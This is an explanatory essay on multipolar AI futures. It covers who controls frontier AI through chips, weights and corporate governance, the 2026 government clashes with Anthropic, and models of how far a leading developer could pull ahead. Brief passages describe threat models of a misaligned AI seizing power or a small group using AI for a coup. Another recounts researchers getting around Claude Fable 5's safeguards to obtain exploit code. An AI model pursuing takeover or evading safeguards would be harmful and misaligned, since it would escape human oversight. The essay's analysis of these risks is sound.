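# Multipolar AI futures: how a dozen or so powerful actors might share control of advanced AI, and what they would do with it

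## What does it mean for many actors to share control of advanced AI?

A multipolar AI future is one in which several governments, companies or individuals each command advanced AI of comparable power, and none of them can overrule the rest. In a unipolar future, one controller, or one AI acting for itself, can overrule everyone else. A controller is a person, company or government whose instructions an advanced AI system follows and who can change or withhold that system. A subscriber can give an AI model instructions, but the company that owns the model is the controller because it can also retrain the model or close the subscriber's account.

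A unipolar world is also called a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could put down any internal or external threat to its supremacy and would control the main features of its territory, including taxation. The definition is broader than world government in the usual sense. It covers a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Even a moral code could qualify if it required its followers to favour one another and spread until staying outside it was too great a disadvantage for anyone. Twelve separate governments under a treaty that none of them could break would also form a singleton, because a world is multipolar only while its controllers can still act against one another.

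### Counting AI systems and counting controllers

Counting AI systems is a poor way to tell how many actors control them. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run many copies at once. Many people expect the leading AI projects to be running millions of superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than any human) within a decade, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's overview for 80,000 Hours. If one company ran all of these systems and they all obeyed it, there would be millions of AIs but only one controller. A single model can also have several controllers. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so two hostile governments could each run the same one on their own chips for opposite ends.

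The number of controllers also depends on whether we count organisations or the people and groups within them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goal-setter may be a single mind or a collective whose members have goals of their own, so a company can be counted as one controller or as several contending groups. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is an example. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing to sell shares to the public that its founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special share. Together with the employees, the founders can overrule the Long Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. If a dozen organisations controlled advanced AI, a few people in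 each might hold that control in practice.

### From one controller to billions

A future in which a dozen or so actors control advanced AI lies between two extremes. At one extreme, a single actor has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The route to this that writers discuss most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. At the other extreme, billions of people each control an AI that no company or state can switch off.

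Some writing from early 2026 divides the multipolar part of this range into an AI oligopoly, where a few powerful AIs hold one another in rough balance, and a fully diluted world with an almost unlimited number of them. The division is based on the number of AIs, but it also applies to their operators if the AIs obey them. It is useful because the two worlds call for different kinds of reasoning. Members of an oligopoly can identify, watch, threaten and bargain with their rivals, so game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, applies directly. In a fully diluted world, no single decision affects the outcome much. The outcome depends more on prices, competition and something like natural selection, in which controllers who put everything into growth expand fastest and the others have to copy them or shrink. Economics and evolutionary biology provide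 the tools for analyzing that world. There is no sharp line between the two worlds, and a dozen is only a convenient figure for a group small enough to bargain face to face.

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, has two axes: whether AI-automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop AI. In the Big AI scenario, a few companies take over the market, and in one ending they control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. In one ending of another scenario, Decentralised mayhem, a company publishes the weights of a strong model, outsiders remove its safeguards, and ransomware cripples shops, logistics networks and town governments. These stories are invented and aren't evidence, but they illustrate how different the problems with a few controllers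 might be from the problems with very many.

If a dozen actors controlled advanced AI, power would be shared more widely than under a singleton but by very few compared with today. Over two billion people now live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define the extreme case as one where AI lets a single actor or a small group severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can later contest or reverse. Other writers call this last condition lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse. An oligopoly could be the "small group" in this definition. Because "multipolar" only describes how power is divided among the controllers, a multipolar world could still leave everyone else with almost none.

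### What control consists of

A developer builds a model by running an enormous computation on specialised chips. The computation adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its output scores well against targets the developer has chosen. Running the finished model also requires chips, as well as written instructions about what the model should do and refuse, and a decision about who may use it.

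Each of these steps gives someone some control over the system. The owner of the chips can cut off the computing power. Whoever holds the weights can copy, alter or delete the model. The people who write the instructions and training targets decide what it tries to do, and the people who grant access decide who benefits. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. Publishing a model's weights removes only some of this control. Anyone can then copy and retrain the model, but running it for millions of users still takes chips and data centres, which have few owners.

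Different companies can control different layers of the same AI system, as Claude shows. Anthropic trains the model, keeps the weights and writes the rules, but it has depended on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, with Amazon as its main cloud provider. In May 2026 it added a supplier that is also a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which builds its own AI models. Anthropic announced the deal in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. It covered the full capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with over 220,000 Nvidia processors and more than 300 megawatts of power, Quartz (2026) reported. Earlier that year Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, he changed his mind after spending time with the company's staff, and SpaceX had by then moved its own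 training to a newer site. Musk could presumably change his mind again and act on it as far as the contract allows.

In February 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with a customer, the Pentagon, over Claude's instructions. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to a spokesman quoted by Security Management. Anthropic opposed its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it remove the safeguards. The Pentagon then applied the label, and Anthropic sued. On September 25, 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon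 had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge said that a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions is not a supply chain risk under the law. An August ruling against the government in a separate but related case remained in effect.

The Pentagon could refuse to buy Claude and could punish its maker, but it could not make Claude do what it wanted. It was therefore a customer, not a controller, in the sense used here. When it threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, it was threatening to become a controller.

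Companies have an obvious motive to combine the layers within one company. Emily Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres. The more such plans succeed, the fewer outsiders will be able to restrain a controller by withholding something it needs.

### The assumption that AI obeys

All of this assumes operator-obedient AI, which reliably does whatever its controller intends. Value-aligned AI instead acts on good values of its own and refuses instructions that violate them. The two are easy to confuse in practice. When Claude declines a surveillance task, it looks value-aligned to the customer, but if Anthropic could later train the refusal away, the model is still obedient to Anthropic.

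It seems plausible that advanced AI will do as it is told, but this is a large assumption. Some writers make it only for the sake of argument, to ask what worries would remain if the technical problem of alignment were solved. Others expect obedience, partly because buyers want it. The Pentagon, for example, complained that Claude might not do as it was told. Developers also get many attempts at making models obedient. Each generation of models exposes faults that they can try to correct in the next, and the methods they found this way have worked tolerably well on systems that hardly anyone foresaw in 2015. However, those systems are weaker than the advanced AI at issue here, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that present methods of oversight, including human feedback, may fall short as models grow more capable.

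If the actors cannot control their AI systems, their power is only nominal, and the outcome depends on what the systems themselves pursue. Whether other AIs could then contain a rogue one would depend heavily on the offence-defence balance, meaning how the resources needed for a successful attack compare with those needed to stop it.

### From rogue machines to the people who command them

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide readership, and LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short entry on worlds where no single AI or agent takes over, refers to the book. Most early writing on AI risk concentrated on the singleton, in which one machine would improve itself within days or hours, too fast for any rival to respond, and the future would then depend on that machine's values alone. This scenario became somewhat less persuasive once several companies were building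 similar models within months of one another and it became clear that training a successor also takes months.

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose their influence without a takeover. As Chin and colleagues summarize the argument, incentives in the economy, culture and states could each pull those systems away from human preferences as AI gradually displaces people. Other researchers still focus on takeovers. In the older scenario, a misaligned superhuman AI seizes power for itself. Researchers on AI-enabled coups point out a similar scenario in which a small group controls the superhuman AI and it seizes power for them. Making AI more obedient helps against the danger of a misaligned AI but may well make the danger of a coup worse.

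The newer fear does not require a coup either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a milder version in which Americans still vote and the candidate with the best handouts wins, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everybody reads. People go along with it because they are getting rich.

### The four sources of power

The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, defines power as the capacity to get others to do things they would otherwise not do. He identifies four kinds of organisation that provide it. Ideological power rests on people's need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Economic power comes from extracting, transforming, distributing and consuming what nature yields. Mann defines military power as organised physical violence and political power as a state's regulation of a territory, according to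 G. William Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. None of the four is always the basis of the others, and one can turn into another, as when rich people buy political influence or an army overthrows the government it serves.

Mann's scheme is useful here because each source of power has depended on large numbers of people. He writes that in the decades before 1945 the masses came "leaping onstage in the theater of power". They had gathered in cities and factories, served in conscript armies and joined mass parties. Workers and employers fought over wages, but neither could earn a living without the other. This gave ordinary people leverage, meaning something they could withhold or threaten that gave the powerful a reason to treat them well. Rulers also depended on a smaller group, the winning coalition, whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power. Stead and Hobbs list the ways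 AI could weaken both kinds of dependence. AI could do the work, staff the armed forces and enforce the law, and a head of state with loyal AI systems might no longer need the generals and senior officials who could once have staged a coup.

Mann's definition seems too narrow here, because an owner whose factory runs without workers is not getting anyone to do anything. Stead and Hobbs use a broader definition, adapted from Max Weber, in which power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. This definition covers the factory owner, and it suits a world in which those who control AI could get much of what they want without asking other people.

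Mann also considered counting science as a further source of power but decided against it. He argued that science hugely increases what people can do together but gives scientists little power over others, because it serves those who hold the existing sources of power. His example is nuclear power. If AI is obedient, as assumed here, it is in the same position, because it makes its controllers stronger in all four respects and has no aims of its own.

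Controllers might then act on everyone else in three ways: extraction, manipulation and value shaping. Extraction is taking resources from people beyond what they would freely agree to give, as when a state seizes a farm. Manipulation is changing what someone believes or does by bypassing or exploiting their judgment, as when the state has an AI adviser frighten the farmer into signing the farm over. Value shaping is changing what people want or approve of, and not only what they believe or do on one occasion. For example, the state's tutoring software might bring up the farmer's children to feel that all farms ought to belong to the state, which may let the state take over the next farm without force or deceit.

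## Who controls the most capable AI today?

In late 2026 fewer than ten companies, most of them American, train the world's most capable AI. Much of the computing power they use belongs to other companies, and twice that year the US government showed that it could interrupt their business. The number of controllers therefore depends on whether we count chip owners, model developers or the people who can give developers orders.

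### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI found that Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American owners, according to the group's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

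Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. The estimates in its *AI Chip Owners* draw on company disclosures, analysts and press reports, and they leave a significant minority of chips under "Other" owners. They are good enough to distinguish large owners from small ones, but not to rank owners of similar size.

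Counting by country gives China a larger share. Customs records suggest that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. One reason for the difference is that the 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing capacity, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the median is right, all of China had about two million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI alone was using.

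Nearly all these owners share suppliers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. A blockade of Taiwan would hurt all the owners at once, though not equally. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States.

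### Who trains the models

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimated how much capacity five leading developers were using, regardless of who owned it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the medians of those estimates.

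| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
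| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. The figures are also a year old, and computing capacity can change quickly. OpenAI's capacity grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

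The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI estimates exist worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also found that most capacity was used elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their share over the next few years. Google and Meta use many of their other chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts. Both could presumably move some of those chips to their AI laboratories if they thought they were falling behind, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would have to find someone willing to rent them more.

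Computing capacity is only a rough guide to who has the best models. The strongest models on public sale in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Meta had nearly as much capacity as Anthropic, but its models have not kept up with Anthropic's.

A dispute in June 2026 led to one comparison between models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model for general use, and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the demonstration,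 including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was trying to persuade the government that Fable 5 was not unusually dangerous. The tasks were also routine. Anthropic claims a large lead on harder work, saying that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Both claims can be true, since rivals may be nearly level on tasks that most good models can do but far apart on the few that matter most in a conflict.

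Kimi comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese and are some months behind the best closed ones. Anyone with enough chips can therefore control a model about as good as the leaders' models were several months earlier, which greatly increases the number of controllers.

Figures on use are harder to trust, because most come from companies trying to attract customers and investors. Epoch puts OpenAI's users at around one billion. It also estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue probably understates how widely people use Chinese models, since people can download the weights and run them at home without paying the developer.

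### An effective number of controllers

A simple count of five developers treats SpaceXAI as the equal of OpenAI, which had almost three times its capacity. Economists and political scientists have a standard way to correct for this. They square each participant's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Five developers with 20% each give an effective number of 5. If one had 90% and the other four had 2.5% each, the effective number would be about 1.2, reflecting that company's dominance. The squared shares in the table add up to 0.222, so the effective number of leading American developers, measured by the computing capacity they use, is about 4.5. The uncertainty in the estimates has little effect on this figure, which is still 4.1 with Google DeepMind at the top of its range and the others at their medians.

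The more serious problem is that the formula assumes the five are independent. Google rents chips to Anthropic and owns part of it. If Google could direct Anthropic through these ties, the two would count as one controller with 45% of the capacity, and the effective number would fall to 3.1. There is no evidence that Google does this, and Anthropic can use competition from Amazon, which is also a supplier and an investor, to bargain with Google. But as Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and competitor, Google is in a good position to make demands in a crisis.

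All five developers are also American. If the US government could overrule every one of them, the effective number would be 1 for most purposes that matter to the rest of the world. Applying the same formula to countries gives a figure between 1.8 and 1.9, depending on whether the 18% of capacity outside the United States and China is treated as one block or many small ones. The same facts can therefore support an answer of four or five, two, or one, depending mostly on who can give orders to whom.

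### Who gives the orders inside a company

In most companies shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. At some AI companies nobody can dismiss the person in charge, usually because that person holds most of the shareholder votes. Some companies issue shares with ten votes each to their founders and sell shares with one vote, or none, to the public. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta this way, and Elon Musk has a majority at SpaceX. Sundar Pichai runs Google, but in 2025 its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still held just over half the votes in its parent company and could have replaced the board that employs him.

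OpenAI and Anthropic have more unusual arrangements, which their founders designed partly to keep investors from taking over. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Anthropic's founders hold a special share. Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

The best-known test of a non-profit board's control over an AI company suggests that formal authority isn't enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Investors objected, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the employees could take the company's knowledge with them, and Microsoft could give them chips to work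 on. Employees will have less leverage if AI takes over more of their work.

Investors without votes can still influence a company that needs their money. This applies to all the leading developers to some degree and especially to Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no advertising business on the scale of Google's or Meta's to pay for their data centres.

A stock-market listing changes some of this. A listed American company must publish audited accounts and disclose serious risks, and its shareholders can sue directors who mislead them. Outsiders learned the details of Anthropic's special share because the company wanted to sell stock. Listing also gives a company access to far more money and exposes it to investors who may dislike costly caution, though it does not necessarily give them control. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported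 a valuation of more than $900 billion for Anthropic, and a buyer of ordinary shares at that price still could not outvote the founders.

### What the US government did in 2026

The year's first clash was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. In January, Defence Secretary Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the "any lawful use" terms, but Amodei refused on the second day.

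Hegseth formally applied the supply chain risk label on March 3. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, under two different laws, and got opposite rulings. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the label under a 2018 law on procurement security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing tasks the department considered authorized (Huamani 2026, *Federal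 court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

This reasoning could apply to almost any supplier of advanced AI. Every developer can change its model after selling access to it, and this ability is much of what makes the developer a controller. A government that treats it as a security risk has a reason to want the weights and the right to retrain them, or a supplier that will never refuse its demands. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels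 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The second clash affected far more people. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, after learning of the Amazon researchers' report, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

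The matter took 18 days to resolve. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, and says it stops the technique in the report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and significant computing power.

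OpenAI was affected too. At the administration's request, it first released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Wingrove and Metz called the order against Anthropic the government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations. Anthropic had objected that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers.

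The Pentagon had been able to stop buying Claude, but the Commerce Department was able to stop other people from using it, including people who had nothing to do with the government. In June the US government showed that it could block access to a private company's model at a few hours' notice, though it still could not control what the model did.

By September the administration had taken a milder approach. On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although each owns far more chips than Anthropic or OpenAI.

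The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check whether the controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, though according to its text it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

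An outside audit could be useful if the auditor sees enough and can publish its findings. The board committee seems a weaker check in companies where one person elects the board. At Meta, for example, the committee would report on the company's conduct to directors who hold their seats because Zuckerberg votes for them. The meeting itself may be more informative than the text, because it brought together the president and the heads of six companies, who between them could have changed how most of the world's leading AI operates.

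### China's companies and the Chinese state

China has more companies near the frontier than its small share of AI chips would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main domestic chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

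China makes up some of the shortfall through other countries. In 2024 and 2025 it recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. Both routes depend on how strictly the United States and its partners enforce their rules, so stricter enforcement could quickly worsen China's position.

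The Chinese state has firmer authority over its companies than the US government has over American ones. Since 2023, developers have had to register generative AI services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public, and the Communist Party has committees inside most large private firms. In 2020, regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group from listing on the stock market two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech. Ma later gave up control of the company. Other Chinese founders probably took this as a warning, and it is hard to imagine one of them suing the defence ministry and winning, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon in California.

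Counting China as one controller and the United States as five or more is probably about right for a war or a treaty, when Beijing could expect its companies to fall into line. The count is less accurate for everyday business, where Chinese developers compete hard with one another. Several of them also publish their weights, which gives some control to anyone who downloads the files, including foreigners whom the Chinese state cannot command. Control on the American side also looked less divided in June than it had in May.

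### What other countries have and lack

Few other countries have a company or government that comes close to controlling frontier AI. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France, traditional leaders in supercomputing, had become marginal. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, China about 15% and the remaining countries outside the United States about 11%. That would leave the United States with some 69%, only slightly less than now.

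Several middle powers are home to suppliers that the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and Epoch's forecast for Huawei shows how much depends on access to it. Japan supplies specialised chemicals and equipment. These countries could in theory withhold what they sell, but they rely on American protection and customers. So far they have mostly used their position to support American export controls rather than to bargain for a share of control over AI.

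The Gulf states have money, energy and land for data centres. They can become large investors in the companies that use AI chips and, if the US government lets Nvidia sell to them, large owners of chips themselves. However, Epoch warned in April 2026, during the war in Iran, that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

India has very many users and engineers but little computing capacity relative to its population. The European Union has a market that companies are reluctant to leave, and it can fine those that break its AI Act. It also has Mistral, a French developer that publishes some of its models. Fines can make a company change a product sold in Europe, but they can't keep a model available there if the company or its government decides to withdraw it. On June 12, people outside the United States lost access to Fable 5 because of an order from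 the US government, which they hadn't elected.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

The discussion of capability above covers only models that outsiders can use or at least know about, and access even to these is uneven. In April 2026 Anthropic shared its Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions, saying it was too good at finding security flaws to distribute widely. By June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic chose which other powerful companies could use one of its strongest models, and the government then decided which of them could regain access.

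Developers also have models that no customer can use, if only because every new model exists inside the company before release. Anthropic's stated reason for limiting access to Mythos could also lead a company to keep a stronger model entirely to itself.

If that became normal practice, the public would lose its main way of judging how far apart the controllers are, which is for customers and testers to compare their products. A company could fall a year behind in what it sells and still be ahead in what it uses for its own research, and rivals and governments would have to rely on inspections, leaks and espionage to find out.

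## Would one controller pull ahead of the rest?

A lead of a few months can be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how fast AI is improving. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Cotra worries that the same few months will amount to a much larger gap in capability once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

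Suppose that rivals reach every level of capability 12 weeks after the leader does. If capability doubles every T weeks, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(12/T)

If capability doubles every 48 weeks, a 12-week lead is a quarter of a doubling, so the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as its rivals. If it doubles every 4 weeks, the same lead is three doublings, so the leader is 8 times as capable. If it doubles every 2 weeks, the leader is 64 times as capable.

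Capability has no natural unit, but for illustration it can mean the useful work an AI does per chip. The table below gives OpenAI a 12-week lead, puts the other four leading American developers level, and uses each developer's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Without any lead, OpenAI has 28% of the total and the effective number of developers is 4.5.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's factor | OpenAI's share of effective capacity | Effective number of developers |
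|---|---|---|---|
| 48 weeks | 1.2 | 32% | 4.3 |
| 24 weeks | 1.4 | 36% | 4.1 |
| 4 weeks | 8 | 76% | 1.7 |
| 2 weeks | 64 | 96% | 1.1 |

The advantage lasts only as long as the fast growth does. Suppose the doubling time drops from 48 weeks to 4, stays there for 24 weeks and then returns to 48. The leader's advantage climbs from a factor of 1.2 to 8 during the first 12 weeks, holds for another 12, and falls back to 1.2 over the next 12 while the rivals finish the same burst of growth. The leader would have about eight months to make its advantage permanent.

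### What the calculation leaves out

Followers can also learn from the leader, which the discussion so far has left out. They can read its papers, hire its staff and train their own models on the answers that its models give to customers. Just knowing that a method works saves them from trying others that don't. This probably explains much of why the leading companies have stayed so close.

Stealing a model is faster than imitating it. A rival that stole the weights could erase a 12-week lead overnight if it had enough chips to run the model, though the leader would still have its staff and whatever it was training next. A company can make imitation harder by no longer selling its best model, because rivals then can't see the model's outputs, but this does little to prevent theft.

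Training time also limits how far a leader can get ahead. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a company with a 12-week lead could finish at most one new generation before its rivals reached its starting point. Capability could double every 2 weeks only if most of the gains needed no full retraining. Developers can already make some gains this way by rewriting the software and instructions around a finished model, which takes days. Future systems may also learn new skills as they work, but it is unclear how far such improvements can go.

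AI researchers, human or artificial, also need chips for their experiments, and all the developers depend on the same few suppliers. New chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build, however clever the buyer is. A leader with better AI might earn enough to outbid its rivals for existing chips, although Google designs its own and wouldn't have to sell them.

Over longer periods, diminishing returns matter most. Write C for capability and suppose that AI does all the research, so that the speed of progress depends on C itself:

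rate of progress = k × C^p

Here k is a constant and p measures how much a better AI helps with the research. If p is 1, an AI that is twice as capable makes progress twice as fast, so the doubling time stays constant and the leader stays ahead by the same factor. If p is more than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before and the gap keeps widening. If p is ½, capability grows with the square of time. A leader one year into this process would be 1.7 times as capable as a rival 12 weeks behind, but only 1.05 times as capable after ten years.

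Nobody knows the value of p, but circumstantial evidence suggests it is below 1. Developers must multiply their training computation to get each further improvement of the same size, and algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate even though far more people and chips now go into improving them.

A recent change, described by James Tillman in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of the Oxford research group Forethought, may help leaders. Early reasoning models did better when they spent more computation on a task, but only up to the largest amount they had used in training. Some newer models keep improving far beyond that point, as did the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which trained with 1,600 simulations per move and could use many more in play. A developer with such a model could put 10^24 operations into a single problem, such as finding a more efficient training algorithm, without first training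 the model on many problems of that size. Tillman thinks developers began to master this only in the last year, and perhaps only in some fields. If it spreads, the company that can afford the most computation at a critical moment could gain a larger advantage than its lead in weeks would suggest.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use.

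METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests mainly on an index of many benchmarks, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

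The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

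Outsiders can't check the assessment properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Withholding them makes sense for a company that wants to keep its lead, but it will leave the public least informed about AI research when a lead in it matters most.

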